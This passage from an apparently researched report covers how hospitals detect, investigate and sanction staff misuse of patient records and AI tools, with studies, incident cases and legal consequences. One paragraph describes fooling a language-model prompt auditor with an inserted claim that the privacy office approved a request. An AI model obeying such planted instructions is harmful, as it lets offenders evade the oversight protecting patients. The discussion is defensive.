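The volume also remains a problem. If 6% of the week's accesses were unexplained, reviewers would have about 270,000 to check. *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* reports a smaller exercise at a university hospital, which sorted more than 60,000 accesses into plausible and questionable ones. Staff and outside experts checked the results by hand, and the hospital's data protection officer could then concentrate on the questionable accesses instead of a random sample. Fabbri argues in Healthcare IT News' *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says* that hospitals should consider the context of accesses, not just count them. He founded Maize Analytics, which sells auditing software, so he has a commercial interest in that view, but the Michigan results give it some support.

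### Learning from cases that privacy officers have judged

A hospital with records of past violations can train a model to recognise similar ones. Boxwala and colleagues (*Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, 2011) described each access by 26 features drawn from two months of logs and other hospital data. Privacy officers labelled 1,291 accesses as suspicious or appropriate, and the researchers trained two standard kinds of model on the labels. They tested the models on 58 accesses that the hospital had separately investigated and found improper, which makes the results unusually good evidence. The models flagged 76% and 79% of these accesses, while a simpler baseline method flagged none.

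Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering*, continued this work with 34.1 million accesses from two Boston hospitals, of which security experts had labelled 1,504. They borrowed a technique from services that recommend films. These services predict how much a viewer will like a film from the ratings the viewer has given and the film has received. The model similarly predicts how likely a given kind of employee is to misuse the record of a given kind of patient. When one improper and one proper access are picked at random, the model gives the improper one the higher score about 99% of the time, compared with 97% for an ordinary statistical model.

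These figures depend on how the officers chose what to label. They first identified suspicious employees and then sampled those employees' accesses, so every employee in the data had either only violations or none. A model could have scored very well by memorising names, so the researchers removed the identities of staff and patients before training. The labelled sample also had about one violation for every seven proper accesses, a far higher rate than in an ordinary day's log.

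The hospitals acted on predictions from the earlier study. One employee faced dismissal, and others received warnings and training. Some had not known that looking up a relative was forbidden. Each investigation was slow because officers had to telephone people, interview supervisors and search several systems. Menon and colleagues add that the officers cared more about seeing why an access looked wrong than about further gains in accuracy. A chart of the model's scores showed, for example, that the records of patients who had been dead for over a year tended to be accessed improperly.

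### Comparing staff with their teams

Hospitals without labelled cases of misuse can look for employees whose access to records doesn't fit the pattern of any team. *Detection of Anomalous Insiders in Collaborative Environments via Relational Analysis of Access Logs* (Chen and Malin, 2011) describes a system that links employees who open the same patients' records and infers communities from those links. It then measures how far each employee is from their nearest colleagues in the network and flags those who are unusually distant. In a test on six months of logs from a large medical centre, with simulated users added, the system detected the simulated users better than several competing methods did.

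However, this method scores the employee's behaviour as a whole. A nurse who opens 400 records properly and one out of curiosity will still look like a typical member of her ward. Later methods score each access by checking whether the group of employees who opened a record becomes noticeably more alike when one of them is left out. That might expose a lone intruder in a patient's file, but it might work less well for a celebrity's record, because if 30 curious employees open it, they can resemble a team.

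Researchers have since tried many other algorithms, mostly without examples of real misuse to test them on. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, reviewed 18 studies and compared methods on simulated logs. For anomaly detection, about 66% of the most precise method's alerts were correct, and a different method found the most misuse, at 98%. A more recent paper on neural networks, *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, still describes tests on real audit logs as rare.

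### Why a good detector produces mostly false alerts

Misuse is so rare that even an accurate detector can overwhelm its reviewers with false alerts. Suppose a hospital has 1,000,000 accesses a month, of which 100 are improper. Its detector catches 90% of the improper accesses and wrongly flags 1% of the proper ones. It will raise 90 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alerts will be real. On a sample like the one from Boston, with one violation for every seven proper accesses, about 93% of the same detector's alerts would be real.

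The hospital therefore adds a filter, based loosely on Fabbri and LeFevre's work, that removes accesses by staff who have a care relationship with the patient. It removes 95% of the proper accesses before they reach the detector. But staff who were treating the patient made 40 of the 100 improper accesses, and the filter removes those too.

| | Detector alone | Filter, then detector |
|---|---|---|
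| Proper accesses examined | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| Improper accesses examined | 100 | 60 |
| False alerts | 9,999 | about 500 |
| Real alerts | 90 | 54 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 9.7% |
| Recall | 90% | 54% |

If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, the filter cuts the work from about 2,500 hours a month to about 140. Few hospitals could turn that down. The detector still catches 90% of misuse by staff who have no connection to the patient, but it now misses all misuse by staff who do have one, including the doctor who wants to embarrass his patient in a boundary dispute and the therapist with a grudge. A hospital that studied only its confirmed cases might conclude that people never misuse the records of their own patients.

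Random checks would not make up for this. The filter sets aside about 950,000 accesses, of which 40 are improper, so a reviewer who checked 500 of them at random each month would find an improper one about once every four years.

### Using language models to read the prompts

Prompts may help detect the misuse that the filter hides, because they can show what a treating doctor wanted. A language model could read each prompt along with the employee's role and the patient's current care, and judge whether the request serves that care. It would pass "Draft a discharge letter" but flag "Find something here that would embarrass her", even though the doctor was entitled to open the record.

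Suppose 20 of the 40 hidden offenders also used the hospital's AI tool, and treating staff sent 50,000 proper prompts that month. If the model catches 80% of the improper prompts and wrongly flags one proper prompt in 1,000, reviewers get 16 real alerts and 50 false ones, a precision of about 24%. If it wrongly flags one in 100, false alerts rise to about 500 and precision falls to 3%. The scheme is worth having only if the model wrongly flags very little ordinary clinical work, which often mentions drinking, abortion or violence for good reasons.

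Research on language models as auditors has so far concentrated on other kinds of logs. *Audit-LLM* (Song et al., 2024) divides the work between several AI agents. One agent breaks the investigation into smaller questions, another builds tools to answer them, and a third uses the tools to reach a conclusion. Pairs of agents then debate their conclusions to reduce errors. The main test data, CERT, consists of artificial records of logins, emails and file copying at an invented company. Good results on this data would not show that a model can tell whether a doctor is acting out of curiosity or doing her job.

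A user can also mislead a model that audits prompts, for example by adding a sentence telling it that the privacy office has approved the request. The hospital should have the model treat the whole prompt as evidence and ignore any instructions in it, though models do not always manage this. A cautious offender can avoid suspicion more easily by asking for an ordinary summary.

### Dividing inspections when staff can anticipate them

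If a hospital always checks accesses to celebrities' records first, staff will learn that ordinary patients' records are safer to open. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, model this as a game in which the employer commits to a policy and a would-be offender, who knows the policy, picks the best target. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The employer can inspect one of several targets and inspects target i with probability pᵢ. It also sets a punishment x for anyone it catches. The offender's expected payoff from target i is

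pᵢ × (payoff if inspected − x) + (1 − pᵢ) × (payoff if not inspected).

The employer's expected payoff has the same form, with its own values for when the employer finds the violation and when an outsider does. The payoff also falls by a fixed amount, a × x, because harsh punishments make the workplace fearful even when nobody is caught. The employer therefore can't just threaten everyone with harsh punishment and save money on inspections.

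In an invented example, a hospital can inspect one of two accesses to patient records. An employee who escapes inspection gains 60 points from prying into a famous patient's record and 30 from prying into an ordinary patient's. An employee who is inspected gains nothing and is punished.

| Punishment | Chance of inspecting the famous patient's record | Employee's payoff, famous | Employee's payoff, ordinary |
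|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | −60 | 30 |
| 60 | 50% | 0 | −15 |
| 60 | 57% | −9 | −9 |
| 30 | 60% | 6 | 6 |

With a punishment of 60 points, always inspecting the famous patient's record leaves the ordinary patient's record open to abuse, while inspecting the famous patient's record 57% of the time deters prying into either. With a punishment of 30 points, prying is still worthwhile even under the best division of inspections. The lowest punishment that deters prying into both records is about 42 points. Anything harsher leaves the hospital worse off without deterring this employee further.

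Later models more closely resemble how a real privacy office works. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for several inspectors with different specialities and a separate punishment for each target. In the 2018 Vanderbilt study's model, the hospital varies the order in which it checks types of alert and caps the time spent on each, so that staff cannot count on one type always being checked last.

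In the 2019 Vanderbilt study, an expert helped assign payoffs to seven types of alert. If an offender gains G by going undetected and loses L when caught, prying stops being worthwhile once the hospital inspects a share G ÷ (G + L) of the alerts. The last column gives this share, calculated from the study's figures.

| Alert: employee and patient share | Alerts a day | Gain if missed | Loss if caught | Inspections needed to deter |
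|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 197 | 400 | 2,000 | 17% |
| Department | 29 | 400 | 2,250 | 15% |
| Neighbourhood | 140 | 450 | 2,500 | 15% |
| Address | 11 | 600 | 2,500 | 19% |
| Surname and neighbourhood | 25 | 650 | 3,000 | 18% |
| Surname and address | 15 | 700 | 5,000 | 12% |
| Surname, address and neighbourhood | 43 | 800 | 6,000 | 12% |

These shares add up to about 72 inspections a day. The study tested budgets of 30, 50 and 70, so none was large enough to deter a rational offender through inspections alone.

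### Warning people before they open a record

Yan and colleagues tried to deter more misuse with the same number of inspections by adding warnings. When an employee requests a suspicious record, the system may show a warning that the access may be investigated, and the employee then chooses whether to proceed. The inspections take place later.

Suppose the hospital can inspect only 10% of the same-surname alerts. Without warnings, an offender expects to gain 0.9 × 400 − 0.1 × 2,000 = 160 points, so he goes ahead every time. Now suppose the system shows a warning for 60% of these alerts, chosen at random, and the hospital inspects only accesses that followed a warning. An offender who sees a warning faces a one-in-six chance of inspection, which reduces his expected gain to zero, so he gives up. He still goes ahead in the 40% of cases without a warning, but the same number of inspections now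 prevents 60% of attempts.

In the researchers' model, warnings improved the hospital's expected score by 16% with 30 inspections a day and by 77% with 70. These results assume the lowest penalty for each honest user deterred by a warning, and a small reserve for investigating repeated attempts. The percentages are changes in the model's score, not in the number of violations prevented.

At Vanderbilt, 18.6% of users who received a warning gave up. The researchers assume these were honest staff, because offenders are so rare. Some may have opened the wrong record by mistake, but others may have needed it to treat a patient. When the researchers raised the assumed loss from each user giving up tenfold, the gain with 30 inspections fell from 16% to 7%.

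The model also assumes a single, perfectly rational offender who knows how likely an alert is to be inspected. But staff often look up a neighbour on impulse, and few nurses could say what share of alerts their hospital inspects. A trial of warning emails has since tested how real staff respond. A more fundamental limitation is that these models assume each inspection establishes whether the access was proper. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lists noisy or partial verification among the problems its guarantees do not cover. An inspector who asks a treating doctor why he opened his patient's record will often have no way to check the answer.

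### Objections to watching staff

A prompt log can reveal more than the records it is meant to protect, because it contains copies of patients' notes along with whatever staff have asked about themselves. A nurse may have used the hospital's AI tool to ask about her own pregnancy or to draft a complaint about her manager. Tewfik and colleagues point out that lawyers can demand access logs in malpractice cases, and they may demand prompts too. People who read the logs could also pry into a colleague's prompts, so the hospital needs to record and review their access too.

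Detectors can be unfair to some groups of staff. A same-surname rule flags employees more often if their surname is common among local patients, and a neighbour rule does the same to those who live in a small town with one hospital. At Michigan, the departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesia and a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital. These staff treat patients whom the database does not link to them. If a hospital investigates such staff more often, it will find more of their violations, and a model trained on those cases will rate the same staff as riskier.

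Monitoring can also discourage proper work. Staff who expect a manager to read their prompts may stop asking the approved tool about embarrassing symptoms or their own mistakes. Some will take those questions to a personal account. The Vanderbilt figure suggests that even a mild warning changes behaviour. However, nobody seems to have measured how often prompt monitoring drives staff to unapproved AI tools.

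The law requires some monitoring of staff, as the US HIPAA Security Rule does for hospitals, and limits monitoring beyond that. In Europe, the leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), in which an employer read an engineer's private messages on an account he had opened to deal with customers. The European Court of Human Rights held that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy. It told national courts to consider whether the employer gave notice, how far it intruded, what reason it had, and whether a less intrusive measure would have worked.

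Under the GDPR, consent is rarely a sound basis for monitoring staff because employees can seldom refuse their employer freely. Employers normally have to rely on a legal duty or a legitimate interest instead. Systematic monitoring will often require a written risk assessment beforehand. The purpose rule protects staff as well as patients, so a hospital that keeps prompts to detect misuse should not quietly use them to find out which nurses work slowly. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a say over technology that can monitor staff. The EU's AI Act classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour as high-risk, and this may cover a model that scores nurses' prompts.

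American employers have more freedom to monitor staff, particularly on their own systems and after giving notice. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. Federal labour law may also protect nurses who use their hospital's chatbot to draft a joint complaint about their shifts.

A hospital can reduce the intrusion by having software combine the logs and show reviewers only the employee, the record and the time of the prompt. Reviewers would read the prompt itself only if the access had no explanation and a second person approved. This would work well for the nurse who opened her neighbour's record without a task that required it. It would miss the doctor in the boundary dispute, because his access has an explanation and only the text of his prompt shows misuse. To find him, software would have to read the prompts of staff the hospital has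 no reason to suspect. Patients could help with such cases, because a patient may know about a quarrel that her hospital does not. Fabbri and LeFevre designed their explanations partly for an online portal where patients can see who opened their records and why.

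## Investigating an alert and deciding what follows

When a patient complains about an unexpected name in that portal, or the hospital's software raises an alert, the hospital knows only that an access needs explaining. Most alerts are false even after filtering, so an investigator should expect most of the staff she looks into to be innocent.

In *Public AI App Data Exposure*, Jungco (2026) advises companies whose data has reached a public AI app to verify the exposure, preserve evidence, contain the risk and assess whether they must notify anyone. These steps suit careless disclosure, but if the employee may have meant harm, the investigator must also protect the person the data is about and find out why the employee wanted it.

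### From the alert to a decision

Suppose the alert concerns the appointments clerk who sent the hospital's AI tool 40 queries about his former partner. The investigator should first preserve the evidence, before the clerk hears about the alert, because he may be able to delete his conversations. She copies the access log, the prompts, and the rota and appointment lists for the days of the queries, because the hospital may overwrite them. She notes who made each copy and when, and lets only a few people open the copies, since they contain the patient's details.

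The former partner's safety comes next. The hospital can block the clerk from opening her record and move her appointments to another desk. Suspending his whole account would protect more patients, but it would also alert him. If the queries suggest that he plans to wait for her at the bus stop, the hospital should warn her and call the police, even if that spoils the inquiry. It should first find a safe way to reach her, because he used to live with her and may still have access to her email or post.

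The investigator then checks the records for a work-related reason. The clerk may have been covering the physiotherapy desk that month, or a doctor may have asked him to rearrange the patient's treatment. A ten-minute check might clear him before anyone confronts him.

If the records do not explain the queries, she should ask the clerk about them. She can show him the entries and ask what each was for, since he may have an explanation she had not considered. In Britain he may bring a colleague or a union representative to a disciplinary hearing. His line manager should not run the inquiry, because the manager may have given him the task.

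The investigator should wait until then to classify the conduct, using the five questions about entitlement, purpose, quantity, recipient and output. She should also record how sure she is. An employer usually needs to find only that misuse is more likely than not, but a criminal conviction requires much stronger proof. Sometimes nobody can tell, and the hospital should record that instead of compromising on a minor charge.

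When an investigation clears the clerk, the hospital should tell him in writing, correct any staff list that caused the false alert, and make sure its software is not trained on his case as an example of misuse.

### When to leave the images to the police

As soon as anyone suspects CSAM, the employer should call the police and let them examine the file. It should not open the file to check, copy it as evidence or send it to a manager for a second opinion. The same applies to images made with AI from photographs of real children.

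One reason is that the investigator could commit an offence herself. In England and Wales, courts treat copying or downloading an indecent image of a child as making one. People who need to do this to investigate crime have a defence, but a school has little reason to rely on it when the police can investigate instead. US federal law offers a narrow defence to someone who possessed fewer than three images, promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, and let nobody else see them. A technician who exported 200 images for the headteacher would not qualify.

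Opening a file can also change the record of when someone last used it, which may matter at a trial. And unlike the school, the police can search a teacher's home, as they did in the North Carolina case.

Suppose a pupil tells her headteacher that a teacher has made a sexual picture of her. The headteacher should write down the pupil's words and phone the police without asking to see the picture. She can have the school's IT staff switch off automatic deletion of the teacher's files and prompts, so that they are preserved without anyone viewing them. She should keep other people away from his work laptop, and ask the police before she blocks his login or speaks to him, because a warning would give him time to wipe a drive at home. The school must keep him away from pupils in the meantime, so it needs to agree with the police on what to tell him.

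Software can raise false alarms here too, as it did when a father photographed his son for a doctor. If it flags a dermatologist's picture of a child, the hospital can check for an appointment and a note about clinical photographs without opening the file, then give the police what it finds.

### Johns Hopkins Bayview

On 22 October 2026, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore began mailing letters to patients whose details an employee had uploaded to a public AI tool. The upload affected 3,182 patients, according to Diaz (2026) in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*. According to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), the employee uploaded a spreadsheet about admissions and treatment between May and September, which included patients' names, record and account numbers, dates, departments and medications.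 The hospital had not approved the tool and discovered the upload during an internal review.

The published account does not give the employee's reason for uploading the spreadsheet. The hospital responded with reminders about its policies, information about approved tools and more training, which fits careless disclosure better than abuse.

The hospital told the employee to delete the prompt, the conversation and the file from the tool's history. It also asked the company that runs the tool to delete the data. Both steps were sensible, but neither proves that the data is gone. A conversation the user has deleted may remain in the company's backups or safety logs. A written confirmation of deletion would not by itself show whether anyone at the company had read the spreadsheet, or whether the company had already used it to train a model. It also would not cover a copy of the answer that the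 employee had saved elsewhere. A hospital in this position should ask the company how long it keeps uploads, whether it trains on them, and whether anyone opened this one.

Deletion can also destroy evidence. If an employee used a personal account, the employer can easily obtain the prompts only from that account. The investigator should ask the employee to export the conversation in her presence, store the copy securely, and only then have the employee delete the original. This matters most when there may have been several uploads. *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of American reports, describes an employee at Lake Burien Transitional Care Facility in Washington State who repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries that included patients' names, diagnoses and medications. The state wrote to the families of 12 patients there, and a similar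 incident at Western State Hospital affected four more. Both facilities told the staff involved to delete everything they had uploaded before deleting their accounts. Deleting the uploads first makes sense because someone who has closed an account may no longer be able to reach its contents, but the investigator should save a copy before anything is deleted.

Late discovery makes the evidence harder to find. At Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, staff entered patient data into AI tools between 10 and 20 June 2026, and the institution found out on 6 September, at least 11 weeks later. A provider that kept its logs for 30 days would have deleted the relevant ones by then. The data included patients' record numbers, examination dates and clinical details, as well as the names of healthcare providers, but not patients' names. Stempniak (2026) reports in *Patient info improperly used in radiology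 AI research, academic institution says* that the staff were doing research. In May, someone at Loma Linda University Health also uploaded a file of orthopaedic patients' details to an outside AI platform for research (Loma Linda University Health, 2026). An ethics board had approved that study, but approval of a study does not cover every tool a researcher might use for it.

### Whom to tell, and how soon

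Under HIPAA, a hospital must presume that an improper use or disclosure of patient data is a breach unless it can show a low probability that the data was compromised. It has to consider what the data was, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. Asking the AI company to delete the data can help with the last factor, more so if the company confirms what it did than if it only acknowledges the email.

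The hospital must then notify patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If 500 or more patients are affected, as at Bayview, it must also tell the federal health department within the same period. It can report smaller breaches once a year. The hospital would include the nurse's prying into one neighbour's file in its annual report, but it would still have to send the neighbour a letter. If she had opened his file by mistake, in good faith and in the course of her work, and had not used or shared what she saw, her access would not legally be a breach.

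European deadlines are shorter. Under the GDPR, an organisation must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Three days is rarely long enough to interview everyone, so the law lets an organisation supply the details in stages.

A letter should help its reader do something about the harm. Bayview offered patients 12 months of free credit monitoring, which can detect fraudulent borrowing, but the spreadsheet contained no Social Security numbers or financial account details. Credit monitoring does not help a patient who worries that others will learn which medicines she takes. The most useful fact for the clerk's former partner would be the clerk's name. Breach letters do not normally include it, but the hospital should tell her if she needs it to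 stay safe.

### Working out what a child protection worker typed

An interview matters most when investigators cannot tell from the logs what an employee typed. The fullest public example is *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the privacy regulator of the Australian state of Victoria. According to the law firm Corrs, OVIC was the first privacy commissioner in Australia to make findings about an employee's use of generative AI at work.

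In about September 2023, the worker used ChatGPT to help write a report to the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences that did not concern the child. A team manager signed off the report. About a week later, a lawyer for the department read it before a hearing and noticed strange language and a poor assessment of risk. The report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but also listed the doll among the "age-appropriate toys" it cited as evidence that the parents looked after the child well.

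The department interviewed the worker, who admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the writing more professional, but denied entering names or other identifying details. The department's logs recorded only which staff had visited the ChatGPT website, but colleagues described demonstrations in which the worker had typed in clients' names.

OVIC concluded that the worker had probably entered names for this report too. The suspect passages were full of names, and someone trying to save time was unlikely to have taken them all out and put them back. Someone careful enough to do that would also have noticed what the report said about the doll. None of these points is strong alone, since replacing names in a document can take seconds and the demonstrations were separate occasions. Together they make a reasonable case on the balance of probabilities, though probably not one that would support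 a criminal conviction. The department's secretary replied that nobody could definitively confirm that the worker had entered personal information. That is true, but the regulator did not have to meet such a high standard of proof.

The department then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year, and found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 of them. The signs included American spelling, unusually sophisticated wording and glowing descriptions of families. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from a colleague's poor work. They could have checked how often the same signs appeared in reports written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Without such a test, ChatGPT use in the 100 cases is only suspected, and it would be unfair to discipline anyone on that basis.

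Asking staff more widely was no more informative. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The department emailed them to ask how they used such tools, and ten replied.

The department withdrew the report, submitted a new one and told the people affected. The mother, the father and the carer said they felt anxious or overwhelmed at the news. The errors had not changed any decision about the child.

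The worker resigned, which limited the department's inquiry. OVIC held the department, not the worker, responsible for failing to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure. When the worker wrote the report, the department had general policies on technology and privacy, but no specific rules on generative AI, no training on it for ordinary staff and no technical block. OVIC ordered the department to block 15 named AI tools for child protection staff until 5 November 2026, and to keep Microsoft 365 Copilot from them. The department could apply to have the restrictions lifted earlier if it showed that other controls worked.

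The American incidents of 2026 are known mainly from the organisations' own notices, which contain no comparable account of the evidence. But the notices suggest that people elsewhere had the same reason as the Victorian worker, which was to save time on routine writing.

### A trial of warning emails

Some misuse may need only a quick warning. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, tested this at a large academic medical centre in the United States. Between January and July 2018, its monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened the records of patients they were not treating and had no permission to see. The hospital emailed 219 of them on the night of the access and did not contact the other 225. The email said they had opened a record without a known work reason and that unauthorised access violates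 privacy.

| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further improper accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Of these, to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |

If the warned employees had repeated the offence at the same rate as the others, about 88 of them would have done so. Only four did, and chance cannot plausibly explain so large a gap.

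However, the article describes the warned employees as randomly selected, while calling the trial "nonrandomized" and following a reporting guideline for such trials. It does not explain how they were selected or compare the two groups' jobs. If managers had influenced the choice, they might have warned people who were less likely to offend again. But for selection alone to explain the result, it would have had to put 90 of the 94 repeat offenders in the unwarned group, which would be hard to do even on purpose.

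The statistical section describes a test that compared "medians in unreimbursed Medicaid costs of nonprofit and for-profit hospitals". Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, has nothing to do with this trial, so the sentence probably comes from another paper. It also describes a t test, which compares means, not medians. This careless editing lowers confidence in the checking of the article, but the main result rests on simple counts that any reader can compare.

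Culbertson worked at Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records, and so had a commercial interest in the finding. The trial also took place at only one hospital, and others may have a different culture or less reliable alerts. The researchers report that the hospital later verified every access in the trial as a real violation, whereas most hospitals would also email warnings to many innocent staff, who may start to ignore them after receiving several.

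Of the 326 repeat accesses, 313 were to the same patient's record as the first. The emails therefore mainly stopped people from going back to a record they had already opened, perhaps to follow a relative's illness. The other 13 were to a new patient's record, all by unwarned employees. This suggests that the emails also deterred access to new patients' records, but the evidence is much more limited.

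The hospital disciplined all 444 employees, but only after the trial had ended. The warning therefore worked before anyone in the trial had been punished, presumably because staff learned that the hospital had noticed them, and they expected worse if they continued. While the hospital waited, though, the unwarned employees improperly opened patients' records another 326 times.

The result may not carry over to AI tools. The hospital could see every access because staff used its own records system, but a doctor warned about her prompts can switch to a chatbot on her phone. This would look like a success in a trial that counted only prompts in the hospital's tool. The trial also left out employees who were entitled to open the record, so the doctor who wants to embarrass his patient in a boundary dispute would never have received an email.

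Determined abusers may react to a warning quite differently from curious staff. Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons, received a verbal warning for unrelated minor misconduct in July 2013. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Another skirmish on the boundaries of vicarious liability* (2020), he bore a grudge about it, and he later leaked his colleagues' payroll data. One case cannot show how often warnings backfire, but an employer that warns someone for apparent malice should also restrict that person's access the same day rather than rely on the email.

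### What professional regulators do

Regulators of doctors, nurses, teachers and police officers can bar a person from the profession, which an employer cannot do alone. They can often act even after the person resigns, which matters because someone who leaves one hospital could otherwise go on to misuse data at the next.

*Surgeon who sent wound photos on WhatsApp handed further suspension* (Pye, 2026) describes the case of Isa Alalwani, who worked at Southmead Hospital in Bristol. In July 2022 he sent two photographs of a patient's open leg wound on WhatsApp. A screen in the background could identify the patient. Police found the photographs while searching his phone over an unrelated offence. A British medical tribunal suspended him for six months in February 2026. A review hearing reported in September found that he had not engaged with the process and suspended him for a further year.

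The second suspension was twice as long as the first, although the report mentions no further misuse of patients' data. British medical tribunals are meant to protect the public more than to punish, so they ask whether a doctor understands what went wrong and is likely to repeat it, which they cannot judge if he does not take part. The same approach would help the doctor who pasted a note into her personal chatbot account if she reported it the next morning, told the hospital what else she had uploaded and switched to the approved tool. Repeated misuse, lying to investigators, a vulnerable victim or a sexual or financial motive would count against an offender.

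Giving so much weight to remorse can be unfair to someone who denies a false charge, because a tribunal that wrongly finds against him may then treat his denial as a lack of insight. English judges have warned tribunals to be careful about this. The danger is greater in AI cases if the evidence consists of suspicious wording, as with the 100 files in Victoria.

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has recently taken a harder line on staff who read patient records out of curiosity. In July, *Reading patient files out of curiosity could now cost NHS workers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that staff who read records without justification risk dismissal, criminal investigation and prison. The offence in section 170 of the Data Protection Act carries only a fine, so a prison sentence would have to be imposed under another law, such as the Computer Misuse Act 1990. In September, *"Inhabilitación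 de por vida" para los profesionales sanitarios que espíen los historiales* (Redacción Médica, 2026) reported that the United Kingdom had decided on lifetime bans for health professionals who spy on records, after an increase in unauthorised access.

A lifetime ban would be harsher than the usual maximum. British doctors and nurses who have been struck off can generally apply to return after five years. A lifetime ban would also treat the nurse who looked up her neighbour once like the clerk who followed his former partner for two months. The email trial suggests that most people like the nurse stop when they learn that someone has noticed. Colleagues may also become less willing to report each other if they think a ban is too harsh.

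It is hard to tell whether regulators treat similar cases alike, because employers handle many cases privately and the published cases differ in several ways at once.

| Who | Conduct | Known consequence for the individual |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon in Bristol | Sent two identifiable photographs on WhatsApp | Suspended for six months, then another year |
| Child protection worker in Victoria | Probably entered a family's details into ChatGPT | Resigned |
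| Employee at Lake Burien | Repeatedly uploaded case summaries to ChatGPT | Told to delete the uploads; no penalty reported |
| 444 staff in the email trial | Opened records without a work reason | Disciplined; penalties not published |
| Skelton, auditor at Morrisons | Published colleagues' payroll data | Eight years in prison |

The surgeon disclosed less information than the Lake Burien employee, but had a licence to lose and ignored the tribunal, so the two cases do not show that regulators are stricter about WhatsApp than about ChatGPT. The 444 hospital staff would have been a much better test, because they all broke the same rule at the same employer. If the hospital had published their penalties by profession and number of accesses, anyone could have checked whether it was more lenient with some professions. Another way to measure consistency would be to give several panels the same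 anonymised file and compare their decisions.

### Who pays

Sanctions against an employee do not compensate the people whose data he misused. Victims usually prefer to sue the employer, which has more money. In English law, an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even if it did nothing wrong itself. This vicarious liability generally applies only if the wrong was closely connected with the work the employee was authorised to do.

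Skelton's case tested how far an employer is liable for an employee's misuse of data. Morrisons had entrusted him with passing the payroll data of 126,000 employees to an outside auditor, according to 5RB's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondents)*, a summary by a barristers' chambers. In November 2013 he copied the data onto a personal USB stick, and he later put it on a file-sharing website and sent it to newspapers. He received an eight-year sentence, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court rules on vicarious liability for data breach*. Some of the employees sued Morrisons, and both the trial judge and the Court of Appeal held the company vicariously liable.

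In April 2020 the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed those decisions. As UKSC Blog explains, the justices held that publishing the data online was not part of Skelton's "field of activities", because Morrisons had never authorised him to do it. His job gave him the opportunity, but that was not enough to make Morrisons liable. His motive also counted against the claimants, since he was pursuing a private vendetta rather than trying, even misguidedly, to further his employer's business. The court accepted that an employer can be vicariously liable for data protection breaches in other circumstances.

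This leaves victims of the worst misuse with the weakest claim against the employer. If the doctor's chatbot account leaks her patient's note, the hospital will probably be liable, because she was doing its work. If the other doctor publishes a note to win his boundary dispute, the hospital can cite Skelton's case, and the patient may have to sue the doctor, who may be unable to pay. But Skelton wanted to hurt Morrisons, and making the company pay would have helped him do so, as the trial judge noted with some discomfort.

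Thakerar (2020) argues that employers can still rarely escape liability for data breaches unless a vindictive employee caused them. English courts have held employers liable for staff who sexually abused children in their care, because the job gave the abuser authority over the child. A school could therefore be liable for a teacher who makes sexual images of his pupils, though it would have a better defence if he made them at home from ordinary photographs. An employer with poor security can also be liable for its own failure, whatever the employee's motive.

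Regulators take this last approach. The US health department (HHS) announced in *Snooping in Medical Records by Hospital Security Guards* that Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State would pay $240,000 to settle an investigation. According to Thomson Reuters' *HHS Investigation of Snooping Security Guards Results in $240,000 Settlement*, 23 emergency department guards had used their own logins to open 419 patients' records improperly. The hospital's own breach report led to the investigation.

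The guards acted out of curiosity and, like Skelton, outside the scope of their jobs. The department did not need to decide that, because it could ask whether the hospital had adequate safeguards, as OVIC did in Victoria. The settlement comes to about $573 per record. The money went to the government, and HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so any of the 419 who wanted compensation would have had to sue under state law.
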